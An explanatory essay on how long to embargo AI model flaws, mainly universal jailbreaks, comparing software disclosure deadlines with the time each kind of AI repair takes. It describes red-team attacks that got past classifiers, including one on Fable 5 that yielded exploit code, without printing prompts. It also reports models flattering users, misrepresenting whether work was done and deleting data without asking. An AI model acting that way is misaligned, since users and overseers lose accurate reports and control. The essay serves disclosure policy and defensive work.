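# How long to keep AI model flaws secret when the repair needs retraining

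## Why researchers wait before publishing a flaw, and where ninety days came from

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the product) and publishing the details only after the vendor has had time to act. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that software security has thirty years of experience with the practice. Over that time, researchers began announcing in advance how long they would wait, and many settled on ninety days. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model also has to decide how long to wait, mostly using rules written for software.

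In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer almost any request its developer trained it to refuse. She reports it, and the vendor's engineers confirm it. They can have a filter blocking the prompt and its near variants by next week, but they expect to need five months to train the underlying weakness out of the model. If she publishes once the filter is running, she will be describing a weakness that is still in the model, and somebody may get around the filter. If she waits for the training, users and other vendors whose models may have the same weakness will hear nothing for five months.

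Her prompt is a universal jailbreak, meaning that it gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, across many kinds of request. A jailbreak is one kind of flaw. "Flaw" is broader here than "vulnerability", which in software usually means a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Her jailbreak is a flaw under both of the following definitions. *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The flaw does not need to have been exploited yet. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope.

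Whether the vendor needs a week or five months depends on which part of the system its engineers change. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. A classifier, such as the filter in the example, is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The application consists of the website or app, the account checks, and any tools the model can operate, such as web search. One model usually serves many applications. People reach Anthropic's Claude, for instance, through its website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know which route a reporter used before they can repair anything.

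Retraining means changing the model's weights, either by fine-tuning (training the existing model further) or by a new training run. A classifier update can serve as an interim mitigation, reducing the danger while the vendor prepares a deeper repair.

### From report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled vulnerability reports for decades. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard, ISO/IEC 30111, to what the center's staff see in practice. Most cases follow roughly the same course.

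The finder writes down what she did and how to repeat it, and sends this to the vendor, which acknowledges the report. The disclosure period has usually begun by then. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, counts from the day it notifies the vendor, and CERT/CC counts from its first attempt to make contact. The vendor's staff then try to reproduce the problem and rank it against other reports. This step is less clear-cut for a model than for ordinary software. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer may prove little, and Cattell and colleagues argue that a report has to meet some standard of statistical validity before it counts.

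The vendor then develops and tests a repair and rolls it out to users. The technical details are normally published last, though the order of the final steps varies. CERT/CC lists public awareness before deployment, presumably because computer owners have to hear about a patch (a software repair) before they can install it.

The embargo is the agreed period between report and publication in which finder and vendor keep the details from the public. If the vendor stops answering, some finders give notice and publish, while others turn to a coordinator, a third party that receives the report, informs every affected vendor and helps set the publication date. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its analysts try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor, and begin planning for publication after 45 days. Coordinators are useful for AI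 models too, because some flaws affect many vendors' systems at once, and according to Longpre and colleagues the companies that receive reports do not by default pass them on, so the finder has to notify each vendor.

### What a deadline changes

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder will publish, whether or not the vendor has repaired the flaw. Coordinated disclosure does not require one. The finder may instead agree to wait for an event, such as the release of a retrained model, with a backstop date after which she may publish even if the event has not happened.

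A researcher who can't publish a flaw without the vendor's permission depends on the vendor's goodwill. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide for researchers and companies, describes an arrangement in which the vendor alone decides whether anything is published, and says most bug bounty programmes (schemes that pay for reports) still require it. In the past, researchers whom vendors ignored turned to full disclosure, publishing everything at once and often without warning. A deadline gives the vendor some time, then lets the researcher publish without permission.

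A deadline adds urgency for the vendor. Project Zero (2019) reports that Google's researchers let vendors set the publication date for more than a decade before trying deadlines. During that time, many repairs took over six months and some never came. After the change, one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year span, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. These figures are the team's own, cover unnamed vendors, and have no comparison group. They also come from years when the whole industry was learning to update faster. They are consistent with deadlines working, but can't show how much of the gain deadlines caused.

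Users benefit if repairs arrive sooner. They may also benefit from just knowing that a danger exists. Google argued in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that after a certain point people are better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for example by switching off a service or restricting access to it.

The main reason not to wait indefinitely is rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw during the embargo. Project Zero concedes that there would be no hurry if only the finder and the vendor could ever know of a flaw, but its researchers have repeatedly found that real attackers had discovered the same flaws first. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that ninety-day policies had assumed independent rediscovery to be unlikely. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Google had cited rediscovery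 as a reason for deadlines since 2010.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers who did not know of it. Project Zero argues that a handful of such publications makes little difference in the short term, because its reports usually cover one link in a chain of exploits, and an attacker able to build the rest could find another bug anyway. But it also says that opportunists prefer to wait for published bugs that need little further work, such as design flaws. A jailbreak seems closer to that kind, because anyone who reads the prompt can paste it in.

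### Forty-five, ninety, and thirty more

CERT/CC's period is the oldest of the three. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, announced that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish each vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch was available. CERT/CC aimed to balance the public's need to know against vendors' need for time.

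In the questions and answers attached to its policy, CERT/CC (2000) called 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and judged, without offering data, that a shorter one would not help. It also explained why it would not always wait for a patch before publishing: without a responsible route to publication, people who find vulnerabilities often feel they have to go public to coerce the vendor. Evidence of exploitation would shorten the wait, while "hard" changes, to a technical standard or the core of an operating system, would lengthen it. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline, the exceptions and nearly all the wording.

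In a 2010 post, Google first proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper bound for fixing critical bugs in widely deployed software, and complained that some vendors were using the phrase "responsible disclosure" to put off repairs for years. The company later explained that it had been thinking about how long users should stay exposed before someone tells them, and knew that some bugs would take longer to repair. In the 2010 post, Google also supported researchers in setting deadlines to suit the complexity of the repair, with more time for a design error than for a simple memory bug, so the idea of matching the wait to the repair predates the ninety-day rule.

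Google's Project Zero started in 2014 with a ninety-day disclosure deadline. When Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, it called the choice "middle-of-the-road". It cited deadlines of 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme then at HP that had previously allowed 180. According to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, HP had nine years of data in which vendors patched faster when given deadlines, but Microsoft objected that faster is not always better.

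By then Google had data on 154 Project Zero bugs that vendors had fixed. Vendors had fixed 85% of them within ninety days, and 95% of the 73 that the team had both filed and seen fixed since October 2014. Both percentages exclude bugs that were still open. More importantly, they show that vendors could meet a ninety-day deadline, but not that ninety days serves users better than sixty. Project Zero described its aim as a period that was "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable", which is also about what vendors can manage.

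In 2015 Google also added a grace period of 14 days for vendors with a patch already scheduled. By July 2025 Project Zero had counted 1,927 bugs since that change. Vendors had fixed 1,629 within ninety days and another 238 in the grace period, and the team had published the other 60 with no patch available. The number of fixes made in the grace period suggests that many vendors time their work to the deadline. Project Zero made longer exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors, for which Project Zero lists 216 days.

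Project Zero added the extra thirty days after an earlier policy change failed to speed up patching. Until 2019 the team could publish as soon as a vendor had fixed a bug, so a quick vendor might see the details come out before its customers had installed the patch. Willis (2020) announced that the team would publish every bug on day 90, whenever it was fixed. The team hoped that vendors who wanted more time for installation would patch earlier. It also wanted more thorough repairs, because too many vendors were fixing only the reported symptom, and attackers could revive the exploit with small changes. A year later Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in patch times and continuing complaints. The new policy gave vendors ninety days to produce a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users thirty more to install it.

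Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets publication 30 days after the patch if the vendor releases one within 90 days. A patch on day 47 means publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 means day 113. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details that day, or on day 120 if the vendor has secured the grace period. Vendors get seven days instead of ninety for bugs that attackers are already exploiting.

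Willis gave no figure for how long users take to install a patch, so the thirty days looks like a judgement. He thought moving to 60+30 would be too abrupt for vendors and expected to reach 84+28 in 2022, partly because multiples of seven seldom put a deadline on a weekend. That never happened, and 90+30 stood until November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* reports that the team then dropped the extra month and scheduled cuts in the deadline to 60 and then 30 days. By then, Willis (2025) had pointed out another delay, between a supplier finishing a repair and the makers of dependent products shipping it to their customers. Project Zero responded with a trial in which it announces that a bug exists within a week of reporting it, without giving technical details.

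### What the software periods take for granted

CERT/CC and Google wrote these rules for software and occasionally hardware. But CERT/CC accepts vulnerability reports about any system, according to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, so its 45-day deadline could cover a model flaw that it agrees to treat as a vulnerability. Project Zero's ninety days apply to a chatbot's developer only by analogy.

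The analogy carries two assumptions with it. One is that a vendor can produce a definite repair within the period. The other is that users can then install it. The opening case shows how much hangs on the word "repair". Suppose the classifier starts blocking the jailbreak on day 7 and the retrained model arrives around day 150:

| Rule, applied by analogy | Publication if the classifier counts as the repair | Publication if only retraining counts |
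|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 45 days | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero to 2019, 90 days or the fix if sooner | Day 7 at the earliest | Day 90 |
| Project Zero in 2020, always 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero from 2021, 90+30 | Day 37 | Day 90 |

CERT/CC might lengthen its period if it considered retraining a "hard" change. Project Zero's grace period would not help, since it covers only repairs due by day 104. Under the 90+30 policy, the publication date depends on whether blocking the prompt counts as a repair. If it does, a vendor that blocks the prompt in a week faces publication on day 37, which is oddly 53 days earlier than for a vendor that does nothing until the deadline, though the weights are unchanged in both cases.

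Both assumptions are in doubt for models. Cattell and colleagues write that software vulnerabilities usually have clear repair steps, whereas a problem in a model may require retraining, a different architecture or a new definition of the model's purpose. These kinds of repair differ considerably in how long they take and how well they hold.

Installation is uncertain for another reason. Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers, so users have nothing to install. They also cannot see which version they are talking to, or reproduce the problem once the vendor has changed something. Other vendors publish their weights for anyone to download. Everyone with a copy would have to replace it, and anyone who wants the jailbreak to keep working has no reason to do so.

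## How long each kind of repair takes, and how well it holds

A vendor that receives a report of a model flaw can withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version, rewrite the system prompt, update a classifier, fine-tune the model, or train a new one. These take from hours to months. Good measurements are scarce because vendors seldom publish both the day a report arrived and the day the repair reached users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers set the timetable for safeguard updates on their own, even when the reporter has personal contacts at the company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model.

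### Switching off, rolling back and rewording

The quickest response is to switch the model off, which requires no training. The vendor stops sending requests to it and points users to another model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received a US government order about its model Claude Fable 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It disabled the model for every customer that day, including people using it for harmless purposes. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

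A rollback is less disruptive because users get the previous version back. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says its engineers first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the old version over about a day. A rollback only fixes flaws that the update introduced, so it won't stop a jailbreak that also works on the older model. It also undoes the update's improvements.

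Changing the system prompt needs no training either. Someone rewrites the instructions, tests for side effects, and deploys the new text. The wording can noticeably change how a model behaves. OpenAI reports in its system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes goes beyond what the user intended in coding work, and that system prompts stressing persistence can make this more pronounced. But new instructions leave the tendency in the weights. Companies that build products on a vendor's model also often write their own system prompts, so the vendor's changes may never reach their users. Added instructions are also a fairly weak defense against jailbreaks.

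Repairs to the surrounding application can be just as quick. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff combined them with an attack on the model itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. This is one of the few cases with a clear start and end, but OpenAI describes the two vulnerabilities as traditional software ones. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast a vendor can patch its software than of how fast it can repair a model.

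### Updating a classifier

Updating a classifier does not change the main model. Engineers gather examples of what the classifier missed, add harmless requests that look similar, retrain this small model, and check how much of each kind it now blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic generates synthetic examples in bulk from a "constitution", a set of rules staff write about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate more examples.

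The time needed to repair a filter depends on how precise it has to be. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every biology question, because the company feared the model could help someone build a weapon and had not finished a more precise filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that staff spent "several weeks" rewriting the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, producing new training data, retraining the filter, and verifying that it still caught requests for harmful and dual-use research (research useful for both good and harmful ends). Anthropic doesn't say how long each step took, but many of the steps involved deciding what to block and checking the result.

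The company announced the new filter on 7 August, 59 days after the model's launch. In its tests, the update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model by about 85%. The update was meant to remove false alarms, not to stop a bypass, so the timing gives a fair idea of how long a careful rewrite takes when there is no emergency.

Repairs made in response to attacks seem to go faster. From May to August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. The teams met about once a week, and after each round OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how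 long each repair took. The weekly meetings suggest days or weeks, but they don't show when each fix was finished.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides may have different repairs in mind, since a few examples can be enough to train a filter, but making the model itself resist that class of request could well be long-term work.

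### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

The best-documented emergency repair of a classifier, and the most political, involved Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. It was the company's first public model in its powerful Mythos class (MacRumors, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, 2026). Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

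Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers' report reached the government. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the order in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

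Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's review came before the government lifted the controls. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow.

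The model was therefore unavailable for 19 days and returned 22 days after its release. That time includes the government's review and its negotiations with the company. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, so the interval is only an upper limit on the repair time.

Anthropic reports that its classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique and mentions no change to the model's weights. The update increased false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

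The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was, which determines whether any of this was necessary. On 12 June Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic also said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It warned that recalling models over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. After further tests, it reported that weaker models, including a competitor's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

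The administration described the bypass as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. It adds that the bypass had apparently let researchers at Amazon and several other companies extract information useful for cyberattacks. On 26 June, CNAS still considered the severity of the bypass contested.

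Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most concrete evidence on either side. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, on the vulnerabilities in one report, and the tests don't rule out that the same technique would have led to something worse. The administration's case, as CNAS reports it, is based on who made the report and includes no technical detail. The dispute led Anthropic and several partners to start drafting a shared severity scale for jailbreaks.

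### How long a classifier update holds

A filter that stops one reported technique may do much worse against the next. Anthropic's tests of successive versions of its own filters are about the closest thing to a public measurement of this. The design by Sharma and colleagues had one filter for requests and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that Anthropic's staff later found two classes of attack that got through. They responded with three newer designs and had red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to break each one.

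The red-teamers had to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if it got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The last column below shows how many jailbreaks got all eight answered.

| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Jailbreaks that got all eight answers |
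|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the test programme |
| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1, found after 30 hours | 0 |

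The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. It refused 0.05% of real requests in a month-long trial, against 0.38% for the system that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier. With a year to redesign its filters, Anthropic improved security and reduced false alarms, whereas its hurried Fable 5 update improved security by accepting more false alarms.

A zero in the table evidently doesn't mean that there were no jailbreaks to find. The cheap-then-better design has a zero, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version had one flaw in 198,000 attempts and the version before it had five in 569,000, which isn't enough to show that the production version is safer. All the tests concerned weapons questions,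 where companies spend most on protection.

Attackers also kept making progress after January. In February 2026 UK AISI published what CNAS calls the strongest jailbreaking approach to date. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. According to Fable 5's documentation, which CNAS cites, UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to long agentic tasks within days. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, and Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5.

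UK AISI's testers roughly measure a safeguard's strength by how long they have to work to break it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the team, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The older one took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, and the newer one took more than seven hours. This is real progress, as Davies says, but he also says that his team has broken every model it has tried to test. Protection can also vary within a single model. On one, the team took around five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and around ten minutes to get past those against other harmful requests.

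So a good classifier can increase the time a skilled team needs to find a new jailbreak from minutes to a working day or more. Monitoring may slow attackers further. By the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI thought an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and ban the account. But none of these tests measures how long a classifier update lasts in daily use before somebody gets past it, which would be the most useful figure for setting an embargo.

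### Fine-tuning the existing model

Fine-tuning is the shorter form of retraining, and the training itself can be by far the shortest step. The team gathers or generates examples of the behaviour it wants, trains the existing model on them, and checks whether the flaw has shrunk. It then runs regression tests to find anything that has got worse, before a safety review and the roll-out to users.

The best evidence on speed comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. AI agents tried to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes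 on one graphics processor, received a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again. The search ran until the scores stopped rising, or for at most 48 hours.

The agents were scored on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each kind of misbehaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the available improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

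They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, so a method could not win by repairing the flaw in one setting and ignoring the others. They excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The repairs carried over to new situations. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in almost all of a set of simulated conversations. However, the repairs did not generalise when the agents trained against only one benchmark. A researcher who discloses a flaw typically reports one technique with a few examples, and a vendor that trains on those examples alone will probably repair the reported case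 but leave variants of it working. To repair the variants too, the vendor has to collect examples of them before training, and the 30 minutes do not include that time.

The repairs were also partial. In two comparisons on flattery, the full system had closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues then tested a repair closer to a commercial one. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable Anthropic model, before it had received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used around 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

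Sixty hours is short for a model of that size, but it covers only the laboratory search, not the safety review or the roll-out. Chen and colleagues worked on all ten problems together because repairing one can worsen another, and they rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model may well go through. They also expect some failures to appear only during agentic work lasting days, and each test of a repair for those would take far longer than half an hour.

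Speed of this kind also depends on having a good test for the flaw. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can produce compelling results with critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a repair that has failed. They are mainly concerned with work that is hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this difficulty, but a newly reported flaw often has no benchmark yet.

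### A new training run

A new training run takes longest because the vendor repeats much of the work of making a model: preparing data, training, safety training, testing for regressions and dangerous abilities, and releasing the model. The vendor usually releases the repair for one flaw along with the new model's other intended improvements.

Release dates are a rough guide to how long making a new model takes. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then, according to MacRumors, Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That is two new versions in 153 days. These dates show how often users get a new model, but not how long each one took to make, since a company can work on several at once and a point release may be a fine-tuned version of the model before it.

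A repair may not reach every user on the model's release date. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, but its coding product Codex kept the July version (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). A repair in the August version would have reached ChatGPT users but not Codex users, though both were using a model called GPT-5.6.

The table collects the times. The estimates are inferences from the steps involved, and no vendor has confirmed them.

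| Repair | Dated or measured time | Estimate or stand-in | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | Same day (Fable 5, June 2026) | | Every user loses the model |
| Rolling back an update | About a day (GPT-4o, April 2025, OpenAI's account) | | Undoes the update's improvements |
| Changing the system prompt | | Hours to a few days | Weights unchanged; may miss other companies' products |
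| Patching the application | One business day (ChatGPT Agent, July 2025) | | Does not change the model |
| Classifier aimed at one technique | At most 19 days from the government's order, including its review (Fable 5) | Days to weeks | More false alarms |
| Careful classifier rewrite | "Several weeks" (Fable 5 biology filter, August 2026) | | Some false alarms remain |
| Fine-tuning | 30 minutes per attempt and up to 48 hours of search on small models; about 60 hours on an early Opus 4.8 (laboratory only) | Weeks, with tests, review and roll-out | Can worsen other behaviour |
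| New training run | | Months; 153 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, with one version between | Can bring new flaws |

Project Zero's ninety-day deadline for fixing software flaws, if applied to AI models, would have been long enough for every repair here with a dated timeline, but a new training run could easily take longer.

### Whether retraining is the real repair

People who argue for a long embargo usually treat the classifier as a stopgap and retraining as the real fix. This is partly right, since anyone who gets past the classifier reaches the same model as before. Some flaws are also hard for a classifier to detect. Flattery turns up in ordinary conversations about harmless subjects, and an agent that oversteps its instructions may be running commands that would be fine in another setting.

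New models do bring repairs for flaws like these. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by having the new model answer real conversations again from partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking did not show up.

According to the same system card, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work inside OpenAI, although the absolute rate stayed low. OpenAI released the model anyway. It described a remedy as a major focus of its research for "future models" and advised users to supervise the agent's work in the meantime. An embargo lasting until GPT-5.6 would have ended with some flaws reduced and another one worse.

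The case for waiting is weaker for jailbreaks. Davies says that resistance has improved mainly through targeted work on separate classifiers and extra robustness training, and much less through models getting smarter. In his data, a model's score on a test of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. A new model therefore gives little protection unless someone trained it against the reported flaw and related ones, and an outside researcher usually can't tell whether anyone did. Universal jailbreaks still turn up in the newest models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

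Nobody in this debate claims that a complete repair exists. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The reason, according to CNAS, is that a model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no set of examples teaches it the boundary perfectly. The same is true of the classifiers that protect models, and no repair can reach copies of open-weight models. In the opening example, the five months of training would probably produce a model that resists the researcher's prompt and similar ones but that someone else could still break with a new one. If she and the vendor want to tie publication to the repair, they will first have to agree on a test for it, such as the share of attempts blocked when using her technique and variants that the vendor did not train on.

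## The case for a fixed deadline whatever the repair requires

A fixed deadline would spare the researcher and the vendor a negotiation over when to publish. The researcher would set a publication date when she reports a jailbreak and keep to it, whether the vendor has updated a classifier, retrained the model or done nothing.

The main reason to refuse extensions is that vendors have less incentive to hurry if they can get more time by asking. The finder also can't easily tell whether a request is justified, because the vendor knows much more about how long the repair will take. In 2015 Google wrote that deadlines seemed to be improving patch times, "especially when enforced consistently". It didn't compare these with loosely enforced deadlines, but the claim is plausible because a vendor has little reason to plan around a date it expects to move.

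Giving every vendor the same period also stops a biased finder from giving a rival less time than others. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objected that Google is not neutral, because it gains when Project Zero publishes flaws in competitors' products. The worry would be just as reasonable if one AI company tested another's model.

According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Google's Project Zero reported a flaw in Google's own Pixel 10 phone in November 2025, and the Android team patched it 71 days later. That met a 90-day deadline but would have missed a 60-day one by 11 days and a 30-day one by 41. If Project Zero treats all vendors alike under its new deadlines, it will have to publish flaws that take this long to patch while Google's customers are still exposed.

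A fixed deadline also saves finders effort. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero's staff often contact a vendor several times about a single bug before the two sides agree on whether it is fixed. Those conversations would presumably be harder for a researcher working alone and facing a large company's engineers and lawyers.

Finally, a fixed date limits how long users go without information. Project Zero includes that date in its early notices about new bugs. In early November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* listed bugs in Apple's software that the team had reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. An Apple customer can't do much with that entry but knows when to expect the details.

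### Project Zero's policy of November 2026

Silvanovich, a member of Project Zero, announced the team's new policy, "Full X", on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes each vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team will make exceptions if attackers are already exploiting a bug, if someone else has published the details, or if the vendor asks for publication, but none of these gives the vendor more time.

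A similar rule in 2020 did not significantly change patch times, so a fixed 90-day deadline is unlikely to achieve much by itself. The bigger changes are the shorter deadlines to come and what Silvanovich thinks attackers can now do.

Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find bugs faster and make it more likely that several parties will find the same one. They also help attackers work out a bug from its patch by comparing the old code with the new. She suggests assuming that this takes no time, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave. On that assumption, the thirty days that Project Zero used to allow for installing a patch hid the details mainly from defenders and gave users a false sense of secrecy.

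The team dropped the grace period for a more practical reason. A vendor had to request it, and Project Zero had to agree. The team could manage case-by-case decisions when it found a few vulnerabilities a year in a given product, but in some products it now finds several a week. Silvanovich wants a rule that both sides can automate, and a program can calculate a 90-day deadline without human judgment.

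The policy's deadline also doesn't depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a bug can do, but not how likely attackers are to discover it. Risk depends on both, but a more severe bug does more harm whether an attacker finds it during the embargo or learns of it from the publication. So a finder can't decide from severity alone whether to wait for a longer or a shorter time.

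Her argument is weaker if attackers look harder for severe bugs, as they probably do. Project Zero can also use a single deadline because it reports only serious bugs. The flaws reported in AI models vary much more in severity, from flattering people to giving detailed help with weapons.

Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed the bugs it reports and tell them if they haven't, but whether a bug is fixed will no longer affect the publication date.

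### Anthropic's deadlines for other people's software

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity bugs, and to 45 for all others. The new deadlines apply to bugs that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. If whoever maintains the software doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

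Anthropic gives two reasons. Models can now help write repairs, so vendors should need less time. A bug that one model can find is also increasingly likely to be found by someone else using another model, so the details may not stay private for ninety days. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures.

Anthropic and Project Zero agree that AI has made long embargoes riskier, but they disagree on two points. Anthropic varies the deadline by severity, giving vendors less time for the worst bugs. It also waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero thinks attackers will have read the patch by then.

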